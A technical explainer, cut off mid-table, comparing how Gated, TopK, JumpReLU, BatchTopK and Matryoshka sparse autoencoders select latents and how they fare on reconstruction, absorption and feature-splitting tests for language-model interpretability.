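# How TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders Compare on Multi-Metric Benchmarks

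## Sparse autoencoders and why one score is not enough

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models. They hope that each direction will represent something a person can name. Since 2023 they have proposed several competing designs, and until late 2024 they ranked them mainly by how accurately each one reconstructed the original activity.

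### What an SAE takes apart

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector, which later layers use to predict the next token. Some of these numbers are the outputs of individual neurons. Others belong to the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Anyone who runs the model can record all of these numbers.

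A single neuron's activation rarely has just one meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied in tiny networks trained on artificial data. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can give each of thousands of concepts its own direction if the directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up traces of any overlapping concept that is present. When concepts are rare (most text is not Korean), few are present at once, and a simple threshold can filter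 out most of the interference. Under superposition, each neuron contributes to many concepts, so it looks muddled when inspected alone.

Neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that concepts at right angles still produce polysemantic neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), whose setup most later SAE work borrows, shows that a polysemantic neuron can also allow better predictions than one that fires in a single context. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and sees four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the network predicts that case perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average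 loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in the first two contexts, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Whatever the cause, the remedy is to look for directions rather than neurons. Bricken and colleagues write an activation vector **x** as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **b** is a fixed offset, each **d**ᵢ is a direction of length one, and each fᵢ(**x**) is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly that direction is present. The units that carry these numbers are the SAE's latents, and a latent fires when its number is above zero. Many papers call the latents "features". It is safer to keep that word for the concepts the language model itself represents, since whether the latents match them is exactly what is in doubt.

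Recovering thousands of unknown values from 512 known ones is feasible only because the unknowns are sparse. If nearly all of them are zero on any given token, far fewer combinations fit the known values. Solving the problem exactly is still intractable in general, so an SAE makes a fast, one-step estimate. Bricken and colleagues also preferred this crude method because a stronger solver might find structure that the language model, with its own simple layers, cannot use.

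Their latents were often very specific. One latent fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 81% of the tokens that activated it but only 0.13% of the training tokens.

### The plain ReLU autoencoder

The original design has two halves. The encoder computes the latent values, and the decoder turns them back into an activation vector:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

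$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged, so a latent is zero unless the input matches its row of the encoder matrix $W_e$ well enough to overcome its bias. The columns of the decoder matrix $W_d$ are the directions **d**ᵢ, which together form the dictionary. Dictionary width is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 (one latent per neuron) to 131,072.

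Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the latent values. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The decoder columns have to stay at length one, because otherwise training could halve every latent value and double every column, which would cut the penalty without changing which latents are active or the reconstruction.

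Ideally, researchers would penalise the number of active latents. The average of that number per token is called L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. But Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a count changes in whole steps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so researchers use the L1 penalty during training and L0 for evaluation.

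The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives it for a single feature whose true value is 1 whenever it is present. If the latent outputs *a*, the loss on those inputs is (*a* − 1)² + λ*a*, which is smallest at *a* = 1 − λ/2, below the true value. With λ = 1, the SAE reconstructs a 1 as ½. A feature of strength *g* is likewise reconstructed as *g* − λ/2, so every feature loses λ/2, and any feature weaker than that disappears. Lasso regression, which uses the same penalty to select variables, also shrinks the ones it keeps.

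Shrinkage does not make the SAE sparser, because the shrunken latent still fires on the same tokens. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs all change how latents are selected, so that the L1 penalty no longer shrinks the values used for reconstruction.

Another problem is dead latents, which never fire on the evaluation data. An SAE with 16,000 latents, half of them dead, is in effect an SAE with 8,000. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. At four points in training, they found the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and pointed each one at an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They also found a cluster of latents that fired on roughly one token in ten million and almost never had a discernible meaning. These are dead for practical purposes, but a strict count of dead latents excludes them, so it can make an SAE look better than it is.

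### Why reconstruction became the yardstick

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and reported that they had found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together, did not track how interpretable the latents looked and could favour runs with hundreds of active latents per token over much sparser ones. Instead, they read through latents by hand, checked how many were alive and how often they fired, measured reconstruction error, and tested on toy data with known answers.

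Of these, reconstruction is the easiest to automate, and it is already half of the training objective. Besides the squared error, papers commonly report loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary next-token loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction put in, and $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero. Suppose the ordinary loss is 2, zeroing the activation raises it to 10, and the reconstruction gives 2.4. Loss recovered is then 95%. That sounds better than it is. Zeroing a whole activation does a great deal of damage, and Bricken and colleagues thought that percentages measured against such a poor baseline were probably overestimates.

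Any SAE can improve its reconstruction by activating more latents, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of active latents (L0) fixed. The standard procedure is to train each design at several sparsity levels and plot reconstruction quality against L0. The best reconstruction a design reaches at each L0 forms its sparsity-fidelity frontier, and a new design counts as an improvement if its frontier lies above the old ones.

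This test is useful because an SAE that rebuilds activations badly leaves out much of what the language model is using, however readable its latents are. But a good score doesn't guarantee useful latents, and Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient". Their extreme example is an SAE of infinite width with an L0 of 1. It could give every distinct activation vector its own latent, with a decoder column pointing exactly at that vector. Reconstruction would be perfect and no SAE could be sparser, but the SAE would be a lookup table. One latent would fire only on the seventh word of a particular sentence, and no latent would represent what two sentences had in common.

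Real SAEs are nowhere near that limit, but the same pressure still distorts their latents in ways that researchers have learned to recognise.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Feature splitting happens when several narrower latents each cover part of one general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of a small SAE that has a latent for punctuation marks, and a larger one that has separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Each narrow latent's decoder column still contains the general direction, so that direction cannot be switched on or off by itself.

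Researchers disagree about how much feature splitting matters. Bricken and colleagues, who first described it, were fairly unconcerned. Their 512-latent SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and their 4,096-latent SAE had three. One of the three preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third responded to base64 that encoded readable text, a distinction they had not thought to look for. On this view, a wider dictionary shows the model in more detail. Bussmann and colleagues object that the language model may well use the general concept, in which case a dictionary without it omits something the model uses. A split can also correspond to no real distinction in the data. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Makelov and colleagues in which the data contain only two features, yet a dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower training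 loss than the best dictionary of two.

Feature absorption is harder to spot. A general latent remains, but it fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent fires there and includes the general latent's direction. In Bussmann and colleagues' example, a latent fires on every word starting with E except "elephant". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the effect and traced it to hierarchy among features. Every "elephant" token is also a "starts with E" token, so the specific feature never appears without the general one.

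A short calculation shows why training favours the gap. Suppose the "starts with E" and "elephant" directions have length one, are at right angles, and each have value 1 when present. In the solution without absorption, both latents fire on "elephant", for an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 2λ. In the alternative, the decoder column of the "elephant" latent keeps its length of one but points halfway between the two directions, and the encoder keeps the "starts with E" latent silent on that word. The "elephant" latent alone, firing at √2, then rebuilds the same vector exactly, which lowers L0 to 1 and the penalty to about 1.41λ. There is also a smooth path between the two solutions. Shi and colleagues give a version of this example, without the rule that decoder columns have length one, in which the penalty falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general direction, while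 the reconstruction stays perfect. They add that this does not prove that the best possible SAE always absorbs, only that the loss falls towards absorption in the case they analyse.

An absorbed latent is dangerous in practice because it looks normal. Someone who checks the tokens on which it fires most strongly will see words beginning with E and label it "begins with E". Bricken and colleagues had already noticed a similar pattern, in which their Arabic latent sometimes missed the prefix "al-" and another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Chanin and colleagues worry most about uses such as monitoring a model for bias or deception, where a detector that misses some cases for no apparent reason could give false confidence.

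Feature composition occurs when an SAE merges independent concepts into one latent, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle". It does not require a hierarchy between the concepts. With three colours and three shapes, six separate latents can describe every object with two active at a time, while nine combined latents need only one active at a time, which is sparser. Combining uses up width quickly, since ten attributes with three values each would need 59,049 combined latents but only 30 separate ones, so a wide dictionary has more room for it than a narrow one. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders et al., 2024) uses a model with just two hidden dimensions to test whether the sparsity penalty causes SAEs to learn common combinations instead of the underlying features.

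The sparsity-fidelity frontier doesn't measure any of these distortions, and SAEs that have them may score better on it. Suppose two SAEs both have an L0 of 40. One uses two latents to represent "elephant" and its first letter, while the other uses a single latent for both and has one left to reconstruct something else about the token. Other things being equal, the second SAE reconstructs better but has a worse "starts with E" latent.

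Better reconstruction can also come from harmless sources, such as undoing shrinkage or finding more accurate directions, and then the concepts might improve too. The curve alone doesn't show which has happened. For this reason, Bussmann and colleagues built the Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries to protect general concepts, and accepted slightly worse reconstruction in return. Karvonen and colleagues assembled SAEBench for the same reason. Its eight metrics cover much more than reconstruction, so comparing designs on them can test whether those that reconstruct better also find better concepts.

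## How TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders select latents

A latent's pre-activation is the number the encoder computes for it before applying the ReLU. The plain design keeps every positive pre-activation. Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs each use a different rule to keep fewer, and leave the decoder unchanged.

Zero is a poor cut-off for deciding when a latent fires because overlapping directions interfere with each other. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates this with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent. Suppose the pre-activation is 3 when the concept is present and at most 0.5 when it is absent. With a ReLU, the latent fires on many tokens unrelated to the concept. Lowering the bias by 0.5 prevents this, but also reduces the correct activations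 from 3 to 2.5. The bias controls both when the latent fires and how strongly, so no single value gets both right. The four newer designs all move the cut-off without changing the values above it.

### Gated SAEs

A Gated SAE has two encoders side by side. One produces a gate value for each latent and the other a magnitude. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, define them as

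$$\mathbf{z}^{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}}, \qquad \mathbf{z}^{\text{mag}} = W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}$$

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(z^{\text{mag}}_i) & \text{if } z^{\text{gate}}_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a gated autoencoder, only the sign of the gate value affects the output. Whether that value is 0.1 or 10, the magnitude encoder determines how strongly the latent fires.

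Training the gate is awkward. A penalty on the number of open gates would have no slope, for the same reason that nobody can train on L0 directly, so the designers put an L1 penalty on the positive gate values instead. That penalty only ever pushes gates shut. Something else has to push them open when a latent is useful, and this is the job of the third term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f})\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{z}^{\text{gate}})\|_1 + \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{z}^{\text{gate}}))\|_2^2$$

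The third term, the auxiliary loss, runs the gate values through the decoder as if they were latent values and measures how well they reconstruct the activation. This trains the gate like an ordinary ReLU SAE, except that the decoder is "frozen", meaning that this term cannot update it. The gate values shrink as they would in a ReLU SAE, but the shrinkage is harmless because the output uses only their sign. Freezing the decoder keeps the shrunken values from distorting the dictionary. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the decoder, reconstruction got worse.

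Running the decoder twice adds 50% to the compute for each training step. Total training time usually increases much less, because much of it is spent generating the language model's activations. A second encoder matrix would also add 50% to the number of parameters, so gated autoencoders tie the two matrices. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ times a learned positive factor, $e^{r_i}$. The gate and the magnitude then use the same direction with separate scales and biases, which adds two parameters per latent. Untying the matrices gave no improvement and made reconstruction slightly worse.

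Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a simpler way to correct shrinkage than using a Gated SAE. On a one-layer language model, they trained a ReLU SAE, froze it, and learned a correction to the size of each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the ReLU SAE and the Gated SAE. Most of the Gated SAE's gain seems to come from better encoder and decoder directions, which a correction after training can't provide.

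Gated SAEs can still have many dead latents, even with the resampling that the original version relies on. *Jumping Ahead* reports around 40% dead latents at one of the three layers it tested in Google's Gemma 2 9B language model. A modified loss fixed this without resampling. It multiplies each gate value in the penalty by the length of that latent's decoder column, and it lets the auxiliary term update the decoder, which the original loss doesn't allow.

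### TopK SAEs

TopK does away with the sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took the idea from the k-sparse autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. For each token, the encoder keeps the *k* largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$$

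Their code also applies a ReLU in case one of the *k* largest values is negative, but this almost never happens at reasonable settings, so L0 is *k*.

Take an SAE with four latents and *k* = 2, and two tokens with these pre-activations:

- first token: (3.0, 2.6, 2.2, 0.1)
- second token: (1.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)

TopK keeps 3.0 and 2.6 for the first token and 1.4 and 0.3 for the second, and passes them to the decoder at full size. To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues fixed which latents fired on each token in trained SAEs, then solved for the values that would reconstruct best. For ReLU SAEs, these values were higher on average than the encoder's. For TopK SAEs, they were neither higher nor lower on average.

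Under TopK, a latent outside the top *k* contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss gives its weights no gradient. A latent that is outside the top *k* on every token therefore stays inactive, or "dead". Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when nothing was done to prevent this.

They had two remedies. The simpler one is to start training with each latent's encoder row pointing the same way as its decoder column. The other is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains dead latents on whatever the live ones have missed:

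1. Flag a latent as dead if it has not fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million.
2. Compute the error that the SAE leaves on the current token, **e** = **x** − **x̂**.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and decode those alone to get an estimate **ê** of the error.
4. Add ‖**e** − **ê**‖² to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

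With AuxK, a dead latent that points towards something missing from the reconstruction gets a gradient, and may grow until it enters the top *k* by itself. AuxK increases compute by about 10%. With both remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

TopK keeps the same number of latents for every token, however complicated the token is. In the example, it discards a value of 2.2 from the first token but keeps 0.3 from the second. Gao and colleagues write that this fixed number is probably suboptimal and that ideally they would constrain the average instead.

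The SAE also overfits to the *k* it trained with. Raising *k* a little afterwards improves reconstruction slightly, but raising it further makes reconstruction much worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss during training, computed with 4*k* latents and weighted by ⅛, fixes this but makes the SAE slightly worse at the original *k*.

### JumpReLU SAEs

JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold θᵢ, which is always positive:

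$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_0$$

Here $z_i$ is the pre-activation, and ‖**f**‖₀ is the number of latents that fire on the token. If the four latents in the example have thresholds of 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 0.05, then 3.0, 2.6 and 0.1 survive on the first token, while 2.2 falls below the third latent's threshold. On the second token, 1.4 and 0.1 survive. The number of latents that fire is not fixed in advance, so it is three on the first token and two on the second.

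The penalty uses the actual count of active latents, so each one adds λ to the loss whether its value is 0.1 or 3.0, and the penalty doesn't shrink the values. The thresholds are hard to learn because the slope of the loss with respect to them is zero nearly everywhere. The loss changes only when a threshold crosses a pre-activation, and then it jumps. In the example, raising the first latent's threshold from 1.0 to 1.1 changes nothing, since 3.0 and 1.4 are both still above it.

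Rajamanoharan and colleagues get round this by looking at the average loss over all possible tokens. If a threshold rises slightly, a small share of all tokens will have a pre-activation in the gap, and the average loss changes smoothly. They derive its slope exactly:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda \Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

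The last factor is the density of tokens whose pre-activation sits right at the threshold. The bracket weighs the two consequences of silencing the latent on those tokens. Reconstruction error rises by the first term, on average, and the penalty falls by λ. (At the exact boundary, **x̂** counts the latent at half its value.)

Suppose that the pre-activation is exactly right and the other latents reconstruct everything else perfectly. Dropping a latent with value θ then adds θ² to the squared error and removes λ from the sparsity penalty, so the slope is zero when θ² = λ. With λ = 4 and a threshold of 1, dropping a latent at the threshold adds 1 to the error and removes 4 from the penalty, so training raises the threshold until it reaches 2. Features weaker than √λ disappear, and stronger ones keep their full value, whereas the L1 penalty would shrink them.

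During training, the density and the average have to come from a batch of *N* tokens. The estimate uses only tokens whose pre-activation lies within a narrow window of width ε around the threshold:

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{\text{tokens in window}} \big( 2\theta_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \lambda \big)$$

In code, this takes only a small change to the usual gradient calculation. The forward pass uses the true jump, while the backward pass substitutes artificial values for the missing slopes with respect to θᵢ. When the pre-activation is inside the window, these values are −θᵢ/ε for the latent's value and −1/ε for the count. Elsewhere they are zero. This method is a straight-through estimator. People often use such estimators because they work in practice, but here the averaged result is a standard statistical estimate of the true slope.

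A window that is too narrow contains few tokens, which makes the estimate noisy, while one that is too wide includes tokens that a small change in the threshold would not affect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a width of 0.001, after rescaling the activations to have an average squared length of one. Smoother windows gave similar results.

In a JumpReLU SAE, the sparsity penalty has a gradient only for the thresholds, so all other weights are trained only to reconstruct the input, as in a TopK SAE. JumpReLU needs no auxiliary loss or sorting, so a training step takes less compute than in TopK or Gated SAEs. *Jumping Ahead* reports few dead latents in JumpReLU SAEs, even without resampling.

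Neither the JumpReLU penalty nor the TopK limit restricts how often any one latent fires. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents made up at most 0.06% of the dictionary, but they tended to be harder to interpret.

### BatchTopK SAEs

BatchTopK applies TopK's fixed limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes a training step that pools the pre-activations of all *B* tokens in a batch and keeps the *B* × *k* largest. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the auxiliary loss that TopK uses to reduce dead latents.

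With the two example tokens as the batch and *k* = 2, the budget is four values. The four largest of the eight are 3.0, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.4, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. Suppose again that the pre-activations are accurate, and that the four directions are at right angles. Each discarded value then adds its square to the reconstruction error:

| Rule | First token keeps | Second token keeps | Squared error, both tokens |
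|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, *k* = 2 | 3.0, 2.6 | 1.4, 0.3 | 4.90 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 2 | 3.0, 2.6, 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 0.05 | 3.0, 2.6, 0.1 | 1.4, 0.1 | 4.97 |

TopK and BatchTopK both use four latents in this example, and nearly all of the difference between them comes from the discarded pre-activation of 2.2. JumpReLU uses five and does worst, but only because the example assumes that every pre-activation is accurate. Under that assumption, the best threshold is the same for all latents, and separate thresholds can only hurt. Separate thresholds are useful when some latents are less reliable than others. If interference often pushes the third latent to 2.2 when its concept is absent, a threshold of 2.5 removes those false activations. If the fourth latent has almost no interference, even a pre-activation of 0.1 may be meaningful. BatchTopK can't account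 for these differences in reliability because it ranks all pre-activations on one scale.

Bussmann and colleagues found that a trained BatchTopK SAE used anywhere from one to more than 80 latents per token. Many of the lowest counts came from the token that marks the start of each text. This token carries little information, but a TopK SAE would still use *k* latents on it.

Because the tokens in a batch share a budget, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. In the example, the second token's 1.4 survives, but it would be dropped if its neighbour had pre-activations of 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7. This is a problem after training, because a latent's value should not depend on an unrelated sentence when researchers use it to analyse a language model. So at inference, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a single threshold for all latents. They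 calculate it by taking the smallest value the batch rule kept in each batch and averaging over a number of batches.

This is still the usual method. Both *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *VFUSE* (2026) train on whole batches and then switch to a threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* calls the thresholded form equivalent, but this is true only on average. If the average cut-off were 1.6, the second token would lose its only latent, and the SAE would reconstruct it from the fixed offset alone.

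### One rule with different thresholds

All four designs come down to comparing a pre-activation with a threshold and passing it on unchanged if it is larger. For Gated SAEs this takes a line of algebra. With tied weights, the magnitude encoder reads the same direction as the gate, multiplied by $e^{r_i}$. The gate value is therefore above zero exactly when the magnitude is above

$$\theta_i = b_{\text{mag},i} - e^{r_i}\, b_{\text{gate},i}$$

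If the magnitude bias is 0.5, the gate bias is −1 and the factor is 2, the threshold is 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5, the same as the third latent's in the JumpReLU example. When the magnitude is 2.2, the input contributes 1.7 to the magnitude and half of that, 0.85, to the gate. The gate value is then 0.85 − 1 = −0.15, so the latent outputs zero.

So a Gated SAE with tied weights is a JumpReLU SAE trained with a different loss. (If the formula gives a latent a negative threshold, that latent behaves like a plain ReLU.) The two encoders can express the same selection rules, so if one SAE beats the other on a benchmark, the difference must come from the weights that training finds.

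TopK fits the pattern with a threshold that changes from token to token. In the example, any threshold between 2.2 and 2.6 selects the right latents on the first token, and any between 0.2 and 0.3 on the second. BatchTopK has one threshold per batch during training, which in the example can be anywhere between 0.3 and 1.4. At inference, it is a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all share one threshold.

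Changing the selection rule after training can worsen reconstruction, however. Gao and colleagues applied a fixed threshold to SAEs trained with TopK. The SAEs reconstructed as well as with TopK when the threshold let through fewer latents than they had been trained with, but worse when it let through more. Gao and colleagues also found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and applying TopK or a threshold afterwards can work better than training it with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0.

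### Setting L0

For anyone who wants to compare designs at equal sparsity, the practical difference is whether they can choose L0 beforehand.

| Design | Threshold belongs to | Sparsity penalty | Auxiliary loss | How the user sets L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | each latent | L1 on gate values | reconstruction from gate values | by trying values of λ |
| TopK | each token | none | AuxK | exactly, through *k* |
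| JumpReLU | each latent | L0 | none | by trying values of λ |
| BatchTopK | each batch, then the whole SAE | none | AuxK | on average, through *k* |

With a sparsity penalty, L0 depends on the balance between λ and the reconstruction error, and that balance differs between parts of a model. In the Gated SAEs that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trained on the residual stream of Gemma-7B, λ = 0.0005 gave an L0 of about 13 at layer 13 and between 28 and 29 at layer 20. Doubling λ to 0.001 reduced L0 at layer 20 to about 8. Reaching a particular L0 therefore means training several SAEs with different values of λ and keeping the one whose L0 is closest to the target.

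To get L0 near 16, 32 and 64 with JumpReLU SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues had to use different sparsity penalties for each model: 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. They also object that *Jumping Ahead* compared some SAEs whose sparsity differed considerably, because it picked the ones closest to each desired L0.

They go too far in writing that a JumpReLU SAE cannot have an explicit target. *Jumping Ahead* itself describes a version that does, with the penalty

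$$\lambda \left( \frac{\|\mathbf{f}\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2$$

which grows as the number of active latents moves away from the target in either direction. In a test on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained SAEs came out close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as ordinary JumpReLU SAEs. The ordinary version still needs a sweep, though, and SAEBench has the same difficulty: Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six L0 values from 20 to 640 and warn that the designs with a penalty may have missed them.

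During training, BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents exactly, but the threshold that replaces the batch rule at inference does not. On text that differs a lot from the training data, more or fewer latents may pass the threshold.

P-annealing, which also appears in the benchmark rankings, changes only the penalty. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) replace the sum of the latent values with the sum of $f_i^{\,p}$ and lower *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary L1 penalty, and a latent with value 32 adds 32 times as much to the penalty as one with value 1. At *p* = 0.2 it adds only twice as much, so the penalty is close to a count of active latents. Training starts at *p* = 1 because it is more likely to get stuck in a poor solution when *p* is low. The method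 works with a plain ReLU encoder or a gated one, and it still needs a sweep over λ.

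## How Matryoshka training works and what it costs

Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs differ in how they choose which latents fire. A Matryoshka SAE can use any of their rules because it changes only the training loss. The loss requires the first few latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the others. It requires the same of several larger sets, each containing the one before it like a Russian doll. This is meant to stop specific latents from taking over cases that general latents should cover.

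### The nested loss

The latents of a Matryoshka SAE have an order, and a prefix consists of the first *m* of them. The reconstruction from a prefix uses only those latents and the fixed offset:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Bussmann and colleagues pick a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix sizes, the largest being the whole dictionary, and add up the reconstruction errors:

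$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term is the auxiliary loss that TopK SAEs use to revive dead latents, times a constant α. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents each affect all five errors, while the last 34,816 affect only the fifth.

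The encoder runs once per token, and the selection rule applies once to the whole dictionary. A prefix doesn't have its own quota of active latents, so its reconstruction uses only those of its latents that fire. Training concentrates most of the activity in the early latents. In an SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents (a sixteenth of the dictionary) supplied 22 of the 32 active latents.

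Each prefix's reconstruction is the previous one plus the contribution of the newly added latents, which limits the extra computation. Using five prefixes increased training time by about 50%. In return, any prefix also works as a smaller SAE. Training an ordinary SAE and keeping only its most important latents also produces a small SAE, and takes less compute. Peter and Søgaard (2025) compare the two approaches in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* and find that the importance of latents in an ordinary SAE follows a power law.

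Prefix sizes can also change during training. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024) used ten prefixes per batch, one covering the whole dictionary and nine with randomly drawn lengths. Nabeshima and Bussmann developed the method independently at about the same time, both borrowing from earlier work on nested representations. They later became joint first authors of the 2025 paper.

Neither scheme protects every pair of latents from absorption. With fixed prefixes, two latents added at the same step are always included or left out together, so nothing in the loss stops one from absorbing cases of the other. With random prefixes, a boundary rarely falls between latents that are close in the ordering, and Nabeshima suspected that some absorption still happens between them. When Bussmann and colleagues compared the schemes on SAEs with about 16,000 latents, random prefixes did about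 as well as fixed ones overall but slightly worse on two concept tests, so they kept fixed prefixes.

They also varied the number of prefixes. With three instead of five, the reconstruction degraded the language model's predictions less, but absorption increased. Ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly compared with five, but made the predictions much worse and the latents less interpretable.

The Matryoshka loss uses only the latent values, so it works with any method of selecting them. Bussmann and colleagues used a plain ReLU with an L1 penalty in their toy experiments and BatchTopK on Gemma. The SAEs in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* use JumpReLU. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use BatchTopK and list Matryoshka as a change of loss function, separately from the activation functions.

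Plain BatchTopK is the control for SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs. A BatchTopK SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with a single prefix, and Bussmann and colleagues matched the benchmark's data order and hyperparameters. A difference in score between the two therefore measures the effect of the nested loss. A difference between a Matryoshka SAE and a Gated or ReLU SAE also includes the effect of a different selection rule.

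### Why absorption stops paying

Take the earlier example again, with "starts with E" as the parent feature (direction **p**) and "elephant" as its child (direction **c**). Both directions still have length one and are at right angles. The child is present on a share *q* of the parent's tokens, and an SAE with two latents can reconstruct all of these tokens perfectly in two ways:

| Solution | First latent | Second latent | Active latents when the child is present | Error of a one-latent prefix when the child is present |
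|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | **p**, on every parent token | **c** | 2 | 1 |
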